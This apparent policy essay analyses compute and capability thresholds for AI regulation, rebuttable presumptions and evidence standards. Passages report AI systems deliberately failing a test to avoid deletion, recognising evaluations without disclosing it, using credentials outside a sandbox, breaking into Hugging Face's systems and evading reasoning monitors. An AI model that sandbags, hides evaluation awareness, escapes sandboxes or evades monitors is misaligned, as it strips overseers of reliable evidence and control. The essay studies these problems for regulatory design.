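Better training methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the reduction at about threefold a year, somewhat faster than the nine-month doubling mentioned earlier. Matching GPT-4 in December 2026 would take about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP at the faster rate and 6.6 × 10^23 at the slower one, both less than a tenth of the EU's threshold.

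These are extrapolations, and Erben and colleagues warn that testing efficiency at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive. They add that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so a threshold that looks sensible one month could be too high the next.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, shows that a model below a compute threshold can match one that is probably above it. DeepSeek trained the underlying model, V3, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. Erben and colleagues estimate that later training accounted for about 20% of R1's total, bringing it to roughly 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, R1 matched the performance of OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI believes exceeded that threshold.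 On those estimates, the EU's presumption would apply to o1 but not to R1.

Efficiency gains may cause a compute threshold to miss more models over time, depending on which models the law is meant to identify. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, those models have mostly stayed above the threshold because leading developers have used the efficiency gains to support larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than training methods have improved. For such a law, the main error is therefore a false positive such as GPT-4.

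If a law targets a specific danger, such as a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, each year's improvements let developers train such a model with less compute. A threshold of 10^26 operations might catch the first model with that ability but miss another trained two years later. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, it drops from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in about 2.1 years. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk by the harm a model could contribute to rather than by its rank among other models, so this second problem matters more for their laws.

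A regulator that discovers a new danger by testing the largest models may have only about six or seven months to prepare before an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, poses the same danger. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, was at the level the leading closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

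A general compute threshold can also miss specialised models. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none that developers had publicly disclosed, so a threshold at that level would miss every known biology model, even if one could design a dangerous virus. Some lawmakers have responded by setting lower thresholds for biology models. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* describes an American rule on investment in Chinese AI companies that prohibits certain deals involving systems above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^24 if the developer trained them mainly on biological sequence data.

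### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from techniques applied after pre-training. Reinforcement learning in particular can greatly improve reasoning with relatively little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning took only about 1% of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. By comparison, DeepSeek used 20% for R1's later training.

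Small models can also improve a lot, at least on narrow tasks. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. They add that small models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason across subjects.

Reinforcement learning counts towards the compute total in the EU and in the three American states, but one FLOP of it may add much more capability than one FLOP of pre-training, so two models with the same total can differ widely in capability. The link between training compute and capability could strengthen again if reinforcement learning becomes a large and similar share of every developer's training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their rate of growth in reinforcement learning for only one or two more years before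 reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that compute-based governance would be entirely invalidated if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them with later training that used little compute. Capabilities would then advance while total compute barely changed. They saw no sign of this at the time, but figures that OpenAI published in late 2026 suggest that part of it had already happened. The figures show how well OpenAI's base models predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, although they were released almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and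 the move to reasoning models.

OpenAI used a small set of test text, and changes in how its models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. The figures also do not show how much total compute each model used, so they cannot show that later training took little compute. Base models have improved again since GPT-5.3, with a large jump by GPT-6.2. Still, the figures show that counting only pre-training compute would have been a poor guide to OpenAI's progress for almost three years.

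Computation at the time of use, known as inference, poses a bigger problem, because none of these laws counts it. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

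Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the example model, with its 100 billion active parameters, writes 10,000 tokens in each attempt, 50 attempts take about 10^17 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the compute used to train it. The user has made an unreliable model fairly reliable without changing its training compute. The method works best where a computer can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming, and less well where checking takes a laboratory experiment.

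Software built around a model can have a similar effect by giving it tools, memory and the ability to work through a long task in steps. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that, because of these changes, training compute no longer determines the capability of the most advanced systems, but still considers training thresholds useful for deciding which models to look at first. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run models this way, as AI agents, grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity generally.

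Adding inference compute to the training total would not reliably identify the models that need oversight. A popular chatbot that answers millions of simple questions may use far more inference compute than a model that works on one difficult problem for a week, without being any more dangerous. The EU can consider autonomy and tools when it designates a model that falls below the threshold, but the three American state laws have no equivalent provision.

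### Compute as a first filter

In spring 2024, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made an economic argument against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. American law regulates banks differently according to their size, and companies generally want to grow, but compute is a cost that developers want to reduce even without regulation. Ball argues that if lawmakers raise the threshold to keep up with the leading developers, it will cover only a few large companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capability with less compute. If lawmakers leave the threshold unchanged, he argues, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

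Developers have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability, but not their total spending on compute, so the leading models are still above the thresholds. Ball's dilemma about where to set a threshold is better supported. A higher one would miss models like DeepSeek-R1, while one fixed at 10^26 could cover a forecast 235 models by 2030. Ball also doubted that covering only the largest companies would achieve much, since they already took safety seriously and tested their models. That is harder to accept after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

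Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept that developers need a clear rule, and think a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty, but they object to using compute as the measure. They point to designs such as Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They also worry that a compute threshold will steer research towards designs that use less compute, for reasons unrelated to safety. Some developers may also deliberately keep a model's training compute just below a threshold.

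Defenders of compute thresholds reply that critics expect too much of the thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in late 2024, proposes that developers test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for dangerous capabilities, and that the government restrict only the models that the tests show to be dangerous. Without any threshold, every startup would have to pay for expensive tests on models that almost certainly pose no such risk. Other measures, such as the number of users, are less closely related to capability, and many are available only after release.

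This two-stage approach is a good answer to the complaint about false positives, as long as the first stage imposes little burden and the second can exempt harmless models. It is less convincing about false negatives. Transformer assumes that new dangers will appear first in the models that use the most compute. That is plausible, but the threshold would still miss smaller models that acquire the same abilities later. The article leaves open whether lawmakers should lower the threshold over time to cover them.

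OpenAI has proposed that developers compare models by how well they predict text, a measure it has published for its own base models. This would reflect more efficient pre-training, which compute does not. But it does not cover anything done after pre-training, and thezvi notes that scores from different companies are hard to compare because their models divide text differently. It also requires a trained model, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts.

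The EU's threshold comes closest to a first filter, because developers can rebut the presumption for models it wrongly includes and the Commission can designate models it misses. The fixed thresholds in California, New York and Illinois allow neither correction. The proposed treaty ceilings would ban training on the basis of compute alone, which is the kind of use Heim and Koessler advise against.

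## Can the line be drawn at what a model can do?

Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, so lawmakers could instead set a capability threshold, which applies the duties to models that tests show to be dangerous. This could cover a small model that is unusually good at cyberattacks and leave out a large one that is mediocre at everything, so fewer developers would need a right of rebuttal. But a test result takes more interpretation than a count of arithmetic operations.

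### What the law has to specify

Suppose a legislature wants extra duties for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. It has to define the harm, choose a test, set a cutoff score, appoint a tester and decide the date on which the result counts.

The harm is hard to define precisely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first but not the second. If a law referred only to "helping with biological weapons", developers would not know which of these it meant.

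Testers cannot measure the harm directly by asking volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitute tasks. Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). According to passages of the company's report quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The first result suggests that the model helps a great deal, and the second that the resulting plans would probably fail. A legislature would have to decide which result matters.

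A capability threshold would also need a cutoff score set before testing. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that the company has not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. Without a cutoff, the company that would pay for extra safeguards decides after seeing the results whether they were bad enough to require them.

Outside testers can help only if they have access to the model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, test Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI tested the next version, but only because Anthropic agreed.

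The date matters because a test measures the model as it was that day. A developer may fine-tune the model a month later, or a customer may connect it to new tools. A single test would miss any capabilities these changes added, but retesting after every change would be expensive.

### Benchmarks for the most advanced models

The EU AI Act already contains a capability threshold in principle, because it treats a model as having high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models. The Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts how to measure these capabilities. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend combining several public benchmarks into one score and comparing it with the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses.

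They demonstrate the method on 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, finds the weighted combination of results that captures the most variation between models. To score a model, a developer writes each result as a fraction and multiplies it by the benchmark's weight: 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. The developer then adds the products and subtracts 5.25.

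OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, got 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2%. This gives

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98,

or 0.99 before the weights are rounded. Any model that scores at least 0.99 would count as having high-impact capabilities. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and would have crossed the line by doing 1.6 percentage points better on the science questions. So a capability threshold has borderline cases too, and a developer can dispute them by arguing about how it ran the test.

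The benchmark line and the EU's compute threshold disagree about several models. The compute figures below are the estimates given earlier.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Benchmark score | At or above GPT-4o's 0.99? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |
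| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.1 × 10^24 | No | −2.66 | No |

The first three rows support testing capability. Meta used more than ten times as much compute for Llama as DeepSeek used for V3, but got a weaker model by this measure. Meta could cite this comparison to try to rebut the EU's presumption.

DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 but came 31st of the 33 models because it kept running out of its allowance of tokens before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out this fault and describe the exercise as a proof of concept. But a developer hoping for a low score would have little reason to look for such a fault, and a regulator who knew the model less well might not notice it.

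They expect some developers to lower their scores deliberately, by training a model to do badly on the tests or by running the tests badly. Their safeguards include precise instructions for running each test, a ban on training with the test questions, and extra questions that only the regulator holds. If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the method the developer said it used, the regulator's result should count. They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, since customers see the same benchmarks. Reputation would discourage it less for a model the company does not sell.

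The threshold would also need regular maintenance. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the reference model and the testing instructions every six months. They used GPT-4o as the reference for February 2025, but by July they thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. They would retire a benchmark once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum, because the scores would no longer show which model is better.

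A single score doesn't show uneven abilities. The score in the example accounts for 69% of the variation between models, and part of the rest comes from models that are strong in one field and weak in another. A model that excels only at finding security flaws could score well below the threshold.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a second trigger to deal with this. A model could be classified as having systemic risk either for its general capability or because targeted tests show it is prone to a particular harm, such as helping with a cyberattack. To limit the cost, every model would first go through a cheap screen. The full set of safety tests would apply only to models that did well on the screen, showed warning signs of manipulation or loss of control, or were meant for high-risk uses.

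Safety tests are not ready to serve as the basis for a legal threshold. Vanschoren considers those for cybersecurity fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage, and many existing tests cover only very specific problems. JRC's *AI benchmarking* (2025), which reviews about 110 studies, describes weaknesses in ordinary capability benchmarks as well.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted either proposal, or any other benchmark, as a legal test of high-impact capabilities. The JRC, which released the studies in October 2025, expected them to inform later policy, but neither represents the Commission's position. For now, benchmark results matter mainly as evidence in a rebuttal or a designation.

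### The NSA's classified threshold

The United States has a capability threshold but keeps it secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

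Developers can choose whether to take part. One that does can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because these partners get the model first. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

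The order gives a developer that disagrees with the NSA no way to appeal. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order creates no enforceable rights against the government. A developer could refuse to cooperate or try to sue under another law, but it would not know what the threshold was, so it would struggle to show that the Director had misapplied it.

The framework was due on 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according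 to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, and a detailed list of dangerous cyber tasks might help attackers. Hiding the threshold itself is harder to justify. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has long published figures such as encryption key length in its export rules while keeping its assessment methods classified, so a company could work out its obligations without seeing the methods. She proposes the same division for AI, along with written reasons, an appeal to another authority, and automatic permission to release a model when the review period ends.

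The last of these would prevent a review from turning into an indefinite ban. It would also let a dangerous model through if officials were slow, unless they used another legal power to stop it. De Mooy accepts this, and would require the government to name that power and explain why it applies.

The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, whatever its training compute.

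### Restricting two models without a published line

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a mandatory power against two Anthropic models. It sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or transferring them to any foreign person. The law firm calls the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented. Under the earlier classification, the letter was a designation, and it was not based on a compute threshold or a published test score.

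The government's reason was national security. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, describes a Reuters report on the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. If that danger was real, it could have continued for months while an agency published a threshold and heard objections, because the models were already in use.

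Anthropic disabled access to both. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, which Anthropic said required it to suspend access for everyone except US nationals. The company did not dispute that the government should be able to stop unsafe models. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it called for a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

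The restriction ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Because there was no published standard, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had made the models safer, the government had found the danger smaller than it feared, or the policy had changed. Other developers could not tell whether their own models would be restricted next. De Mooy adds that the shutdown affected every business that relied on the models, and that none of them had any warning.

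The episode also makes the NSA's framework less voluntary in practice. A developer may legally refuse to let the agency examine a model, but it now knows that the government can use export law to restrict a model within days.

### Company rules that require danger to be ruled out

Some developers have held themselves to a stricter rule than these governments have set. They applied safeguards unless they could rule out a dangerous capability, so an uncertain result meant that the safeguards applied. A rebuttable presumption that shifts the burden of persuasion has the same effect, although here the company both bears the burden and decides whether it has been met.

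In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These included tighter security for the model's parameters and measures to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, especially biological ones. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but applied the protections because it could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models.

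OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated the system as having "High" biological and chemical capability and switched on the matching safeguards, although it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

By late 2026 both companies had reported that their best models reached these lower thresholds. Anthropic's September finding on CB-1 was positive, so there was nothing left to rule out at that level. In November OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol met its High threshold for biology and chemistry and its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to its report as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI tightened internal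 security, added what it called its strongest safeguards so far, and released both models.

The doubtful cases are now at the next level up, where the burden of proof looks lighter. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Under the May 2025 reasoning, Anthropic would have had to ask whether it could rule out CB-2 capability, and some uncertainty might have been enough to require more protection. A company can therefore change how sure it has to be without changing its thresholds.

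Precaution has a downside for users. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's filters blocked some harmless requests because the company wanted a wide safety margin. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and 40% fewer in biology. If the new safeguards are just as robust, as Anthropic says, many of the earlier blocks protected nobody.

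California's SB 53 gives company frameworks some legal force by making it a violation for a large developer not to follow its own. But the developer still writes the thresholds and decides how much proof it needs that a model has crossed one. A statute could let the company keep writing the thresholds, since it knows the technology, but set the standard of proof by requiring safeguards wherever the evidence is evenly balanced.

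### When models recognise the test

All of these arrangements assume that a model does its best in tests and behaves the same way elsewhere. That assumption has become less safe because advanced models often recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

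A model can consider the possibility without acting on it, so the 96% figure does not show that the model changed its behaviour. Anthropic's own audit addressed this more directly. Its investigators used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the investigators found strong signs of this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

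Testers cannot rely on a model to disclose that it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. IAPS also describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then deliberately failed it to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself.

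For a developer trying to rebut a presumption, the trouble is that a low score has two possible explanations. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an even chance that a model has some dangerous ability. Models with the ability fail the test 5% of the time, and models without it fail 95% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 5%.

Now suppose that 30% of models with the ability recognise the test and fail on purpose. Models with the ability then fail 33.5% of the time (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05), and the chance after a failed test is

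0.335 / (0.335 + 0.95) ≈ 26%.

If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability is 93%, barely lower than the 95% it would have been without any deliberate failures. The numbers in this example are invented, but whatever the exact figures, test awareness weakens a developer's evidence that a model is harmless much more than a regulator's evidence that it is dangerous. This is because a model can hide an ability it has but can't easily demonstrate one it lacks.

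Tests of behaviour have a similar problem, because a model may act differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that the model was not supposed to leave. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The improvement may be real, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that the problem becomes harder to detect as models improve, because they should also get better at hiding what they know.

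The forecasts that the EU accepts before training may be less affected by this problem, because developers base them on small trial models, which are less likely to recognise a test. But the usual way to check a forecast is to test the finished model, which is more likely to recognise one.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

Nobody has to rely on one test. Besides testing its models, Anthropic monitors them during training, reviews transcripts of their work inside the company, gives outside testers access and uses interpretability research. Vanschoren recommends adding attacks by human experts and studies that measure how much a model helps people with a task.

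These methods can expose a falsely low score. If a model fails a programming test but solves harder problems every day for the company's engineers, transcripts of that work show that its score is too low. Interpretability can reveal that a model recognized a test even when its output didn't mention it. Anthropic got its 43% figure this way.

How much the combination helps depends on whether the methods fail for different reasons. If three methods each independently miss a hidden ability 20% of the time, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three fail when the model detects that it is being watched, the figure stays close to 20%. Reading a model's written reasoning is especially likely to fail this way. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that some properties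 monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected. Thezvi notes that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

A regulator weighing a rebuttal should therefore ask for some evidence that the model could not have influenced by recognising a test. Records of ordinary work are useful if the model had no reason to think it was being assessed. Training compute is a cruder measure of capability, but a model cannot lower it by behaving differently when observed, which is one reason to keep a compute threshold even where capability tests are available.

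## How strong should the evidence be before a presumption gives way?

No test perfectly separates harmless models from dangerous ones, so a regulator will sometimes accept a rebuttal that exempts a dangerous model, or reject one and burden a harmless model. How much evidence the regulator should demand depends on how likely each mistake is and how much damage it does.

Civil courts usually ask only whether something is more likely than not. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, objects that this leaves out the size of the harms and benefits, which matters a great deal when deciding whether to permit something in future. An examiner should be surer that a driver is safe before issuing a licence to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary one.

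### Weighing the two mistakes

Let C be the cost of imposing the duties on a model that does not need them, and H the cost of leaving a dangerous model without them. If a model is dangerous with probability p, imposing the duties has an expected error cost of (1 − p) × C, and exempting the model has one of p × H. The duties should apply when exempting the model would cost more, which is when

p > C / (C + H).

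H is the harm that the duties would have prevented, minus what the developer of the dangerous model would have spent on complying. It excludes a catastrophe that would have happened anyway, because that is no reason to impose the duties. Kaplow similarly values a prohibition at the harm it avoids minus the private benefit it destroys.

Suppose H is nine times C. The cut-off is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, so the duties should stay in place even for a model that is 85% likely to be harmless. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured them for a real law.

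The cut-off also depends on what the duties require. If they cost $1 million and would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm from a dangerous model, the cut-off is about 0.1%. Hardly any developer could show that the probability of danger is that low, so a law with light duties loses little by using a fixed line. If the law instead prevented the same harm by banning the model, and the ban cost the developer $500 million, H and C would both be $500 million. The cut-off would then be 50%, and many more developers could plausibly show that their models fall below it.

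### What a rebuttal has to show

A presumption gives the regulator a starting probability, which evidence about the particular model can then change. Salop (2017), in *An Enquiry Meet for the Case*, analyses presumptions in American antitrust law this way. He measures the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which here means how many times likelier the evidence is if the model is harmless than if it is dangerous. For a rebuttal to succeed, that ratio must exceed

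(H / C) × (share of models above the line that are dangerous / share that are harmless).

If 80% of the models above the threshold are dangerous, the required ratio is 9 × (80 / 20) = 36. As more ordinary models cross the threshold over time, the dangerous share might fall to 20%, which would lower the required ratio to 9 × (20 / 80) = 2.25.

Suppose 90% of harmless models and 20% of dangerous ones pass a safety test, a ratio of 4.5. If 80 out of 100 models are dangerous, 18 harmless and 16 dangerous ones would pass. Nearly half of the models that passed would be dangerous, far above the 10% cut-off. If only 20 of the 100 were dangerous, 72 harmless models and 4 dangerous ones would pass, so about 5% of those that passed would be dangerous. Passing this test should therefore be enough to rebut an outdated presumption that covers mostly harmless models, but not a well-placed one.

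The same wording cannot suit both situations. The EU's requirement that arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question fits a required ratio of 36 much better than one of 2.25. If the share of dangerous models fell below 10%, the formula would give a ratio below 1, and developers should not have to produce any evidence. The regulator would then need to move the line or take on the burden of proof itself.

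At the other extreme, Salop argues that a presumption should be irrebuttable if the available evidence, or the decision-maker's skill in judging it, is highly unreliable. When 80% of models are dangerous, no single result from the test above could justify an exemption. If the regulator had no better evidence and no way to combine several results, it might as well use a fixed line and spare everyone the work of arguing over exemptions.

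The standard for showing that a model is harmless does not apply to a developer that disputes the compute figure itself. Salop distinguishes evidence that undermines the factual basis of a presumption from evidence that offsets the presumption. If a developer proves that its model never exceeded the compute threshold, the presumption does not apply, and the developer does not also have to show that the model is harmless.

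### Repeated tests and unreported failures

The ratio of 4.5 applies if the developer ran the test once. If the developer is allowed to run it three times and report a single pass, almost every harmless model will pass at least once (1 − 0.1^3 = 99.9%), but so will nearly half of the dangerous ones (1 − 0.8^3 = 48.8%). The ratio then drops to about 2.05, which is too low even for the outdated line.

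The problem is the hidden failures, since three tests with every result reported can be much more informative than one:

| What the developer reports | Chance if the model is harmless | Chance if it is dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test, passed | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| A pass, after up to three tries with failures hidden | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.05 |
| All three tests, three passes | 72.9% | 0.8% | 91 |
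| All three tests, two passes | 24.3% | 9.6% | 2.5 |
| All three tests, one pass | 2.7% | 38.4% | 0.07 |

Three passes out of three would meet even the required ratio of 36. One pass out of three is about 14 times more likely to come from a dangerous model than from a harmless one, but a developer could hide the two failures and present the single pass as evidence of safety.

Companies have already selected results this way on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between anonymous answers from two models. The site let some companies choose which scores to publish, and Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. Meta wanted a high score, whereas a developer rebutting a presumption would want its model to look weak, but selective reporting distorts the evidence in either direction.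 Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every submitted result and limiting how many private variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

The calculation for three tries assumes that they are independent, but repeated tests of similar models usually are not. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how correlated their scores are. In the three-try example, the ratio would stay at 4.5 if all three runs always gave the same result. An outsider who sees only the best score can't work out the correction without knowing how many tries there were and how similar they were.

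Pre-registration deals with this by making the developer file its testing plan before it sees any results. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, the plan should set out what the test will measure, the methods, the level of access to the model, and the criteria for including or excluding tasks. The regulator can then ask for the results of every test in the plan. It should also check which version of the model the developer tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that some developers report only results from models with safeguards applied, which can understate how dangerous a model would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

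Publishing a plan for testing AI assistance with weapons could be dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that national AI safety institutes keep such plans in a restricted repository and review the methods before data collection begins.

Repeat filings create the same problem for the regulator's own decisions. If the regulator wrongly accepts a dangerous model's rebuttal 5% of the time, and judges each filing separately, five filings give the developer a 23% chance of at least one acceptance. The regulator can prevent this by requiring each filing to include all earlier results and to give new reasons, as the EU already does when a developer asks it to reassess a designated model. Earlier failures should count for less if the developer has really changed the model, because they came from a different product.

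### What outside evaluators can add

An outside evaluator has less reason to hide failures, and with enough access it can make the test more informative. In the example, raising the pass rate of harmless models from 90% to 100% would increase the ratio only from 4.5 to 5, while cutting the pass rate of dangerous models from 20% to 2.5% would increase it to 36. Extra testing effort should therefore go mainly into finding dangerous abilities that the ordinary test misses.

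Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a high success rate does not prove that an attack method is a good test for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Suppose that a method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed attack is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one, and two independent failures are 81 times as likely. If the method instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five independent failures are only about 7.6 times as likely with an acceptable model.

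Finding a model's hidden abilities often takes more than sending questions to the finished product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes deeper access, including training details, logs, the ability to fine-tune the model, and "helpful-only" versions not trained to refuse requests. Developers decide how much access to give, and outsiders often get only the ordinary interface, rarely more than a few weeks before launch. A regulator could give a rebuttal less weight if the developer had refused deeper access, because a dangerous model is more likely to pass a shallower test.

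### Why the party with the information should produce it

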